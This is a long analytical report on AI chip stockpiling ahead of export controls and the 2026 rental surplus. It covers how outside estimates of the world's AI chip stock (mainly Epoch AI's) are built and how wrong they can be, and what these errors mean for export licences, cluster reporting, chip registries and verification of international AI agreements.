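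### Stockpiling ahead of export controls

Companies also stock up when they expect a rule to cut off supply. On 15 May 2020 the US government announced a rule that barred foundries that used American equipment from making chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips already in production. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the announcement but continued to ship until mid-September. A week or so after the deadline, one of Huawei's chairmen, Guo Ping, said the company had enough chips for its business customers. He also said it was still assessing the exact size of its stock, because the last chips had only just reached its warehouses. Foreign officials are therefore unlikely to have known how many chips Huawei held at that point.

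After the US restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia made slower versions for the Chinese market, and customers had reason to fear that these would be restricted next. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of them. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800 chips due that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. In October 2023 the US restricted the A800 too. If all of the 2023 deliveries arrived and none of the later ones did, an analyst who relied on the order book would have overestimated the resulting stock fivefold.

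The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, had a similar gap between orders and deliveries. Press reports in April 2025 put Chinese orders at $16 billion or more for the first three months of the year. Nvidia later reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for its quarter ending in late April, all from before the new licence requirement, and another $2.5 billion that it couldn't ship. The periods don't match exactly, and some of the orders were for later delivery, but buyers seem to have received less than a third of what they had ordered.

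When buyers order chips early because they fear a ban, their orders overstate how many they will have, because the ban cuts off the later deliveries. Counting only shipments made after the ban takes effect then understates how many chips they can use, since they still have the ones delivered earlier.

A chip bought early is not necessarily idle. ByteDance could have installed its H20s the week they arrived, which would mean it had only moved up a purchase planned for the following year. To show that a buyer was hoarding, an investigator would need evidence of chips in storage as well as a surge in deliveries.

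### The memory bought before December 2024

Stockpiling is easier to infer for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a company can't use it until someone builds it into a chip, and China's capacity to make AI chips was limited. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese firms were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in anticipation of US controls on selling it to China. The US announced those controls on 2 December.

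The surge may be visible in supply data. Epoch AI estimates how much HBM four large chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use and subtracts the total from world supply. The remainder rose to about 38% of supply in the last quarter of 2024, which Epoch AI considers consistent with the reports of Chinese stockpiling.

Chinese stockpiling can explain only part of the 38% of the world's HBM left over that quarter. The remainder also covers memory for other companies' chips, unused capacity, stock held by partners that Epoch AI doesn't model, and errors in the estimates for the four designers. If the remainder in an ordinary quarter were 20%, for example, the unusual part of the 38% would be 18 percentage points. Epoch AI also warns that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones.

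However, these shares are in dollars. Chinese firms were reportedly buying mostly HBM2E, an older and cheaper type of memory, so their share of units was probably higher than their share in dollars.

Stored high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a particular problem for counts of finished chips. An H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so a million stored stacks could supply 200,000 H100s, none of which would be counted until they were made. A government with a complete record of the AI chips in a country could therefore still underestimate how many would be added the following year.

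### How notice of a rule creates a stock

These cases have a simple logic. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips a month and learns that a ban will start in four months, about as much notice as Huawei had. If it triples its purchases until then, it ends up with 80,000 spare chips, which is eight months' supply at the old rate. In general,

months of supply in stock = months of notice × (purchases as a multiple of normal − 1)

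Official trade records would then show shipments of 30,000 chips a month followed by none, but the company would go on using 10,000 a month for eight months after the shipments stopped. An analyst who projected the monthly shipments forward would expect 360,000 chips a year, and one who saw only that shipments had stopped would conclude that the company had run out.

A government can give less notice of a new rule, but this helps only if buyers haven't already guessed what is coming. After the 2022 controls, Chinese companies could reasonably expect more, and the HBM buying began months before the announcement. Each new rule probably makes buyers react earlier to rumours of the next one. Suppliers also have a reason to help buyers stock up, since they will lose those customers once the rule takes effect.

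In practice, a buyer can stockpile only as many chips as the supplier can deliver. A buyer that wants to triple its purchases during a shortage must get chips that would otherwise have gone to other customers, who may then order more themselves. The stockpile can be hard to find later because the owner bought the chips legally before the rule existed, often with no requirement to report them. To work out what a company holds under an export control, officials must therefore first estimate the stock it built up beforehand, partly in response to their own announcement.

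Rules on renting chips don't cause stockpiling, because nobody can store computing time, though customers can hurry to finish training runs before a rule takes effect. In November 2026 the US government released a rule that blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in South-East Asian data centres, and this freed up capacity. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had rented was up for rent again. At around 140 kilowatts for a GB300 rack, that is enough for at most 150,000 of the newest chips.

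### How Nvidia divides scarce chips

Whether buyers inflate their orders or hoard chips depends partly on how Nvidia allocates them, and its method is not very transparent. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang has always watched closely how the company divides chips among its cloud customers. In February 2024 he told investors that Nvidia tries to allocate chips fairly and to avoid allocating them to customers whose data centres aren't ready.

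If Nvidia consistently applied this test of readiness, it would discourage both kinds of over-ordering. A buyer that wanted 1,000 chips but ordered 2,000 would have to show that it had a building for the extra 1,000, and a hoarder would struggle to get chips for a site without power. This is better than dividing chips in proportion to orders, which always gives a larger request a larger share.

But Amazon's warehouses suggest that the test is weak, at least for the largest customers. Nvidia often sells to server makers, so it may not control when a finished rack goes to a cloud company. It also has to rely on customers' own construction schedules, which gives customers who know this a reason to be optimistic about opening dates. They would then exaggerate how soon a building will open instead of how many chips they need. An outsider could check an opening date more easily than an inflated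 order, because satellite images show whether a building has a roof, although they don't show whether the grid connection will be ready.

Nvidia's discretion can also encourage hoarding, because a customer that believes turning down a delivery would hurt its standing with the company will accept racks it can't use. There is no direct evidence that Nvidia punishes customers for refusing deliveries, but TechSpot has reported an allegation that it kept some smaller cloud companies out of a conference in Berlin because they had added AMD chips or Google's TPUs. Customers who hear such stories may accept deliveries to be safe. Nvidia's approach probably curbs phantom orders better than hoarding, since a hoarder is willing to pay for everything it receives.

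Nvidia also uses its influence to get chips to smaller customers. According to 华尔街见闻, Nvidia is working with partners such as Firmus and SharonAI, through a programme called AICP, to bring more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for rental contracts of one to three years. For most of 2026, long contracts of up to five years had taken up almost all new capacity, because large AI laboratories and cloud companies could borrow more easily. Smaller AI companies would have less reason to reserve five years of capacity if they could rent what they needed for one year.

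### Signs of surplus in late 2026

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply by the end of November 2026. It reported that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

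Other sources also show rents falling, though mostly by less. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. Parekh cites an index of actual rental deals from the trading platform Ornn. In that index, rents had fallen by 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and by 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November. SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour when the market rate was $6.53.

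SemiAnalysis says that the market for contracts of less than three years had been almost at a standstill for most of 2026, so the earlier prices came from very few deals. Prices adjusted when more chips became available and trading picked up again. The falls of 10% to 40% are therefore less surprising than they look, and they are weak evidence about demand.

When a shortage turns into a glut, as in 2022, the usual explanation is that supply catches up, buyers cancel orders they never wanted, and they then use up their stocks instead of buying more. Other causes could produce some of the same signs, but they would affect servers and rental prices differently.

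| Cause | Unsold servers | Rents for running chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres lack power | More | Higher |
| Borrowing becomes expensive | More | Probably higher, since companies rent what they can't afford to buy |
| New data centres open | Little direct effect | Lower |
| A rule frees chips that foreign customers rented | Possibly more | Lower |
| Buyers reserved too much and sublet the excess | More | Lower |
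| People use less AI | More | Lower |

财联社 gives three causes for the fall in prices: the new export rule, higher financing costs and bottlenecks in building data centres. Financing costs and bottlenecks could explain why servers are unsold, but on their own they should push rents up. Rents for the older H100 did rise, by nearly 60% in a year according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), and some analysts attribute the rise to tight credit. Something else must have pushed down rents for the newer chips.

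New supply is the most likely explanation for November's prices. Besides Nvidia's programme and the 300 megawatts freed by the export rule, SemiAnalysis names SpaceX, which is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short leases. The export rule freed only about 8% of the three sources' combined capacity. It may have affected November's prices more than that share suggests, because the freed capacity was already being offered for rent, while much of the rest was due in 2027. Renters could already book 20,000 GB300s for February 2027, which gave them less reason to pay a high price in November.

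A collapse in AI use is the least plausible explanation. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that use has surged, while spending on AI has slowed sharply because cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices. Lower prices could still hurt the chip market later, because an AI company whose customers pay half as much for the same work will eventually find it harder to pay the rent on its chips.

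EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports a claim by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that there are now two markets for GPUs, with prices falling for groups of roughly 5,000 or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. SpaceX rents out both, so Musk has an interest in saying this. But he has publicly asked to rent GB300s to run SpaceX's Grok model, and he will consider only chips that are already powered and online. That request fits the view that large clusters of running chips remained scarce even as smaller ones became easier to find.

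Hoarding usually ends in a glut, and the best evidence of one now comes from AI developers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, based on conversations with brokers, that some developers may have committed to renting more servers than they now need. They are renting out the excess just as new supply arrives. The brokers' accounts don't include the number of chips involved.

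The events of November look more like new supply arriving and some hoarding being reversed than a general glut, though they cover only a few weeks. Clearer signs of a glut would be cancelled orders at Nvidia and TSMC, or falling rents for large clusters. Nvidia might be slow to notice a surplus, because it records a sale when a server maker buys its chips, even if the finished server then goes unsold. In June, JPMorgan estimated that shipments would rise another 43% in 2027, to 23.3 million chips. If buyers need fewer, the excess may first build up at server makers and in cloud companies' warehouses, and it would still appear as growth in Nvidia's sales figures.

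The surplus also makes chip counts easy to misread. When Anthropic gives up 50,000 H200s, SpaceX still owns them, and they still count as running if they stay powered without a tenant. Only the rental records would show that Anthropic had lost the use of 50,000 H100-equivalents.

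## How outsiders estimate the stock of AI chips, and how wrong they can be

No company or government publishes a count of the world's AI chips. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which works them out from company accounts, press reports and satellite images. It estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year. These estimates are good enough to show how fast AI compute is growing, but far too rough to reveal a few hundred thousand hidden chips, which could train a very large model.

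### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports each quarter how much its data-centre business earned from computing products. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and then divides by an estimated price:

number sold = quarterly revenue × the model's share of it ÷ the model's average price

Suppose Nvidia earned $30 billion in a quarter, and an analyst thinks 70% of that came from B200s at $37,000 each and the rest from H100s at $25,000. The analyst would count about 568,000 B200s and 360,000 H100s. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so together they make about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If the B200's true share of revenue was 80%, the analyst would have counted 4% too many chips but 5% too little compute, because the newer B200 gives more compute for the money.

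Jensen Huang's statement about shipments in late 2025 gave Epoch AI a rare chance to check its model. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its total was only about 2% too low in chips but about 7% too low in compute. Epoch AI suspects that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. This is a good result for an outside estimate, but Nvidia discloses more than its rivals do.

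Google doesn't say how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates Google's share of it. To estimate the price of a TPU, it adds up the cost of making one and allows for Broadcom's profit. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 if Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as gross profit. Epoch AI thinks the margin could be anywhere from 50% to 65%, which would put that chip's price between $2,000 and about $2,860.

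The largest known error concerns Amazon's Trainium2 chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The estimate combined a count of about 1.3 million chips in two large data centres with a guess that these held roughly half the total. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI now puts the two data centres at about 1 million, which leaves about 400,000 elsewhere, a third of the number originally assumed.

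Estimates for China are even less certain. Epoch AI's best guess is that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. For most chips, Epoch AI gives 90% intervals that span roughly a factor of two. The Trainium2 case suggests that these ranges can be too narrow.

### Working back to wafers and memory

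Every AI chip uses up wafers, packaging and HBM, so a count of chips implies a certain consumption of each. Epoch AI compares this consumption with the world's supply. For packaging, the calculation is

packaging wafers used = number of chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share that survive packaging)

If 16 packages fit on a wafer and 95% of them work, a million chips need about 66,000 wafers. The calculation for the logic dies also accounts for dies that fail testing. For memory, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the gigabytes on each and the price per gigabyte, then adds the memory lost in failed packages.

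The supply figures are estimates too. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by a wafer price, draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures for packaging capacity, and divides each memory maker's HBM revenue by its market share. Several of its results are close to those of investment banks. For example, it estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while JPMorgan estimates 192,000. But analysts listen to the same earnings calls and read one another's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

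Suppliers make the parts weeks before a chip designer books the sale. Epoch AI gives the lag as 8 weeks for packaging and memory and 12 weeks for logic wafers, though its detailed methodology uses 10 weeks for the wafers. With a 10-week lag, about 77% of the wafers for a quarter's sales belong to the previous quarter, compared with 92% for a 12-week lag. If the quarter's chips needed 100,000 wafers, changing the lag from 10 to 12 weeks would move about 15,000 of them to the previous quarter. Over a whole year, most of these shifts cancel out.

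In 2025, the four chip designers that Epoch AI tracks used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging and 10% of its advanced wafers. A secret producer of AI chips would therefore struggle to find enough memory and packaging, but its wafers could easily go unnoticed among those made for phones.

### Stock that companies report in dollars

Nvidia and AMD hold many unsold chips. These chips used components but have produced no revenue, so Epoch AI has to add them to its component estimates. Neither company says how many it holds. Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished goods and $8.8 billion of finished goods.

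Accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the inventory's value by production cost. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $37,000, so dividing by the selling price would undercount the stock by a factor of almost six. The estimate also depends on the mix of chips. $1 billion of finished H200s, at about $3,480 each, is about 287,000 H100-equivalents, while the same amount in B200s is about 395,000.

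The method passed one test. When the US restricted the H20 in 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20s. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip, that comes to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave.

AMD's inventory is much harder to interpret, because the company also makes ordinary processors for data centres and home computers. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips make up between 15% and 70% of the inventory. AMD had $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, so its unsold AI chips had cost between $375 million and $1.75 billion to make.

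Quarterly figures depend on when the companies built up these stocks, which they don't disclose. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia bought 30% of its stored memory in the third quarter of 2025 and 70% in the fourth. If the split was even, both quarterly figures are wrong but the annual total is unchanged. Epoch AI also assumes that most of Nvidia's stock sells within about a quarter. That seems reasonable in a shortage, but Nvidia reportedly still had about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia had made many of them months earlier.

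### What is left over

The unexplained part of the HBM supply jumped to about $2.65 billion in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese firms were stockpiling. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks of memory to China in December alone, which would explain $1.3 to $1.7 billion of it. The other billion or so could be almost any mixture of inventory, other companies' chips and error.

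For all of 2025, the remainder was about 10% of the HBM market, or $3.5 billion. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes, which cost about $1,200 at $15 a gigabyte, so the remainder could in principle have supplied 2.9 million H100s. But it could also be close to zero, because in about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations the four designers used more memory than the world made that year, which is impossible. The remainder is therefore useful for estimating the most that could have been produced secretly, but it is poor evidence that any secret production took place.

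### Dividing the total among owners

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) estimates how many of the chips each company holds. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It attributes 21% of the revenue in 2025 to Microsoft and about 13% to Meta. The largest buyers probably get discounts of 5% to 10%, so Epoch AI estimates that they have 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

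The estimates for individual owners can't be used to check the total, because most of them are shares of it. The exceptions are companies whose chips Epoch AI estimates from the capacity of their data centres. For xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX now owns, this method gives about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That figure mostly leaves out chips waiting for installation, while the figures for Microsoft and Meta include them.

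Because of smuggling, an estimate of the world total can be accurate while the estimate for one country is very poor. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Chinese customers had officially bought about 400,000 since 2022, so their total was between 700,000 and 2 million. The world total is the same in either case. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer method that uses customs records and puts China's share of all AI compute since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made there. Customs records are presumably least reliable for smuggled goods.

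### Bringing the total up to date

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had data on Nvidia's sales only up to late October 2025, which helps explain why the estimate for the end of the year is so much higher.

A rough extrapolation puts the total at about 50 million H100-equivalents in early December 2026. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, designers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, designers would have shipped another 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026 and about 8 million since, on top of the 20 million shipped by the end of 2025.

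Two other figures support this. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the yearly growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold, which would raise the stock from 20 million H100-equivalents to 52 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter, which would be 22% of the extrapolated total for the quarter, the same share Google's chips had in late 2025. If additions had grown 2.2-fold or 2.8-fold a year instead, the estimate would change by less than 3 million. Any error in the starting figure of 20 million would be in addition to that.

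### A material balance for chips

A material balance is an account in which opening stock plus additions minus removals should equal the stock counted at the end. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon is unusual in publishing both how many chips it makes and how many it sells. In 2025 it made 127,673 and sold 117,436, so its stock should have grown by 10,237. If a count showed growth of only 9,000, then 1,237 chips would be unaccounted for. Cambricon might have scrapped them, used them itself or miscounted, or someone might have stolen them.

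Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of account for plutonium and enriched uranium:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock found

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the gap between recorded and measured material is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error would explain. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that could make a bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by up to 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Sealed fuel assemblies are easier to check because inspectors can count them, so measurement error can't explain a missing one.

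Anyone with factory and warehouse records can count chips in the same way. But an outsider who infers the number from revenue has measurement errors like those of the plutonium plant, and has no stocktaking to check the result against. Epoch AI comes close to a balance for the H200. It infers from a press report about possible exports to China that there were about 2 million in all, which fits with 1.3 million shipped and 700,000 unsold. If each of these three figures had an independent error of 5%, the balance would typically be out by about 124,000 chips, so the disappearance of 100,000 H200s wouldn't stand out.

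### Errors that average out and errors that persist

Suppose an analyst estimates sales in eight equal quarters, with a typical error of 5% in each. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the typical error of the total is

5% ÷ √8 ≈ 1.8%

If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarters dominate the total and the errors cancel slightly less well, leaving an error of about 2.0% in the total. But if the analyst's estimate is 5% too low in every quarter, the total is also 5% too low, however many quarters there are.

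Many of the errors in chip estimates probably persist over time. If Epoch AI assumes too high a price for the H100, its count of H100s will be too low for as long as Nvidia sells the chip. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller designers, which it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, and this lowers every total. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped, which raises every total, though the effect is small while sales grow so fast. Timing errors matter less, because a chip that the analyst assigns to the wrong quarter is still in the total.

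A constant percentage bias doesn't affect an estimated growth rate. If the true stock grows from 20 million to 52 million and an analyst is 5% too low both times, the estimates are 19 million and 49.4 million, and growth is still 2.6-fold. The analyst gets the trend wrong only if the bias changes. Going from 5% too low to 5% too high would make 2.6-fold growth look like almost 2.9-fold. This is likely to happen when chip generations change, because prices and the mix of products are least certain then.

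### Chips sold but not yet running

The earlier formula for the idle share of chips, 1 − 1.61^(−L), also gives the idle share of compute if 1.61 is replaced by the yearly growth factor of the total in H100-equivalents.

| Growth of the total in a year | Idle after a 3-month wait | Idle after a 6-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16% | 29% |
| 2.6-fold (the recent rate) | 21% | 38% |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) | 24% | 42% |

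These shares of compute are larger than the 11% and 21% of chips that the same formula gave for JPMorgan's shipment figures. The chips in storage are mostly the newest and most powerful, so they make up a larger share of the world's compute than of its chips. At the recent growth rate, a wait of just under nine months would leave half of all compute idle. Zitron's claim that most GPUs are in storage is therefore easier to believe if it refers to compute.

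Judging by CoreWeave, a large cloud company, waits are usually shorter than that. In early 2025 it reported about three months between buying GPUs and earning money from them. Epoch AI assumes that this had fallen to about five weeks by the end of the year, and on that basis estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100-equivalents and had 781,000 running. That leaves 8% idle, but the figure depends on the assumed wait and isn't a count of stored chips. Epoch AI's numbers are also inconsistent, because it lists 79,000 stored GPUs but its totals for GPUs owned and running differ by only 23,000. If the 79,000 is right and most are Blackwells, the idle share is closer to 20%. Other companies may wait longer, as Amazon's warehouses suggest.

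A constant wait between a chip's sale and its use, like a constant bias, does not change the growth rate. But if the typical wait rose from three months to six over a year in which sales increased the total 2.6-fold, running compute would grow only about 2-fold. An observer who tracked sales would miss most of that slowdown.

### What one per cent could do

One per cent of Epoch AI's January total of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about a fifth of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, together they would perform 6 × 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 19 days. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

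One per cent of 50 million chips is 500,000, which would perform 10^26 operations in under six days. In about 29 days they would match the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026. So even if the percentage error stays the same, the amount of training it could conceal grows with the stock.

A 5% error in today's total is 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had less than that at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million. The Trainium2 mistake raised the January total by only about 5%, but at about 740,000 H100-equivalents it was slightly larger than the biggest data centre Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

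A developer willing to take 90 days needs far fewer chips. About 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.06% of the current total, would perform 10^26 operations in that time. Estimates based on revenue and average prices are unlikely to become accurate to within 0.06%.

A more accurate world total wouldn't necessarily help an observer find a hidden holding. About a quarter of the Nvidia compute in Epoch AI's owner estimates belongs to companies that Epoch doesn't list separately, many of them smaller cloud firms. If Nvidia supplied around 60% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, that quarter is about 3 million. A buyer could secretly hold 150,000 of them even if the estimate of the world total were exactly right. An observer who wants to track growth mainly needs the estimates' biases and delays to stay the same from year to year, but finding a hidden holding requires knowing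 where particular chips went.

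## Which forms of oversight the errors damage, and what would repair them

These errors suggest an argument against hardware-based oversight as a whole. It has four premises:

1. Hardware-based oversight relies on data about the supply of chips.
2. Hoarding and inflated orders distort those data.
3. The distortion is large compared with the holdings that matter.
4. Nobody can correct it at an acceptable cost.

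The second premise is true of only some figures. Phantom orders inflate the number of chips ordered, and hoarding widens the gap between chips held and chips running, but neither changes the number produced. The third is true of public estimates, which can be wrong by millions of H100-equivalents even though 32,000 are enough for a very large training run. Whether the first and fourth are true depends on the kind of oversight.

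| Form of oversight | Figures it needs | Effect of hoarding and inflated orders |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences with volume limits | Shipped, and still held | Small, though a limit can itself cause hoarding |
| Reports of large clusters or training runs | Running | Small, until someone tries to check the reports |
| Chip registries | Produced, then held | Small for new chips, large for chips sold earlier |
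| Declarations under an international agreement | Held and running | Large, because the owner can switch on a reserve later |
| Location or usage checks built into chips | Running | Large for location checks, because stored chips don't respond |

None of the five needs the number of chips ordered, so the argument has to rest on stored chips and untracked chips.

### New chips and old chips

AI chips come from very few factories, which supports the case for hardware-based oversight. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks: bringing new chips under monitoring, finding existing chips outside it, and preventing misuse of the monitored ones. They think the first is feasible today. If inspectors follow each chip from the factory through packaging to a data centre, the number of chips customers ordered doesn't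 matter. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved.

Defenders can add that a stored chip computes nothing until someone powers it. Amazon's warehouses show that power can be harder to get than chips, so a company can't always use its reserve immediately. Stored chips are also easy to check once the owner declares them, because inspectors can count and seal crates without seeing any data or code.

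Critics reply that millions of chips have already left the factory. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. Smuggled chips may have no paperwork, and states that expect a global ban may stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so the warning comes from a supporter of hardware-based oversight.

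Koopmanschap and Barten agree that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail. They report that Epoch AI has attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to an owner, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Most of the ownership figure is an estimate that Epoch AI made by dividing Nvidia's revenue among its customers. This gives a rough idea of how many chips a company such as Microsoft has, but not where any particular chip is.

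Satellite images can help find the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations.

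Critics are also right that a count of running chips understates capacity. If a company runs 100,000 chips and stores 40,000 of the same kind, the count leaves out 29% of its chips. A company short of power can still use stored chips by swapping them for older ones, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Ten megawatts can run 8,000 H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each, or about 5,100 GB300s at 140 kilowatts a rack. Those GB300s are equivalent to roughly 12,900 H100s, so the swap could increase the company's compute by about 60% without any more power.

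The two sides are mostly talking about different chips, whose shares of the total shift as the stock grows. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that exist on the day tracking begins will make up 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. But growth doesn't reduce the number of untracked chips. If 5% of today's 50 million H100-equivalents escaped the initial count, 2.5 million would still be missing three years later, apart from those that had worn out. Barnett also argues that even if most chips are easy to track, the absolute number of untracked ones may be enough for a large training run.

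### Export licences with volume limits

An official enforcing an export limit needs to know how many chips a supplier has shipped to a customer and whether the customer still has them. Inflated orders don't matter, because the limit applies to deliveries.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a volume limit on rented chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An overseas data centre now needs a licence to supply China-based companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

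If the points are calculated as in earlier US chip rules, a chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs up to about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

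The first premise is false for this rule. An official needs the data centre's rental records to enforce it, so an error of two million chips in Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock would not affect it. Hoarded chips don't affect it either, because a chip in a crate isn't supplying computing to anyone.

A limit on shipments can itself cause hoarding. Suppose a country may import 10,000 chips a year but needs only 6,000. If it loses any unused allowance, its companies have a reason to import all 10,000 and store 4,000. Officials would count the shipments correctly, but anyone who used that count to estimate how many chips were in use would overestimate by 67%. Letting importers carry unused allowance into the next year would remove much of this incentive.

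*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December the US was still deciding case by case whether to license direct sales of the H200 to China, although Nvidia had stopped selling it there. Congress was considering a ban of at least 18 months on sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Smuggling damages export licensing more than hoarding does, because a shipment record that was accurate on delivery can be wrong a month later if the chips have since been smuggled elsewhere.

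### Reports of large clusters and training runs

Governments have set reporting thresholds for computing clusters and training runs, and Ansari (2026) describes the main examples in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The US executive order of October 2023 covered clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations a second and networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, but a new order revoked it in January 2025.

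A capacity of 10^20 operations a second is about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed. Racks in a warehouse aren't connected to a network, so they wouldn't have counted. A company with 40,000 H100s installed and 20,000 in storage could truthfully have said it had no reportable cluster, even though installing half of the stored chips would have created one. Hoarding would therefore have shortened the government's warning. A rule could fix this by requiring companies to report chips they have bought for a site as well as those they have installed.

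A report about a training run depends even less on supply data, because the developer counts operations rather than chips. But governments have to trust the developer's count. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures from companies, and that none has built an independent technical check.

Idle chips become a problem when inspectors try to verify an agreement that limits AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps records of what its chips did and lets inspectors test those records, for example by rerunning some of the work. The data centre then shows that the chip-hours it can't explain are too few for a forbidden training run.

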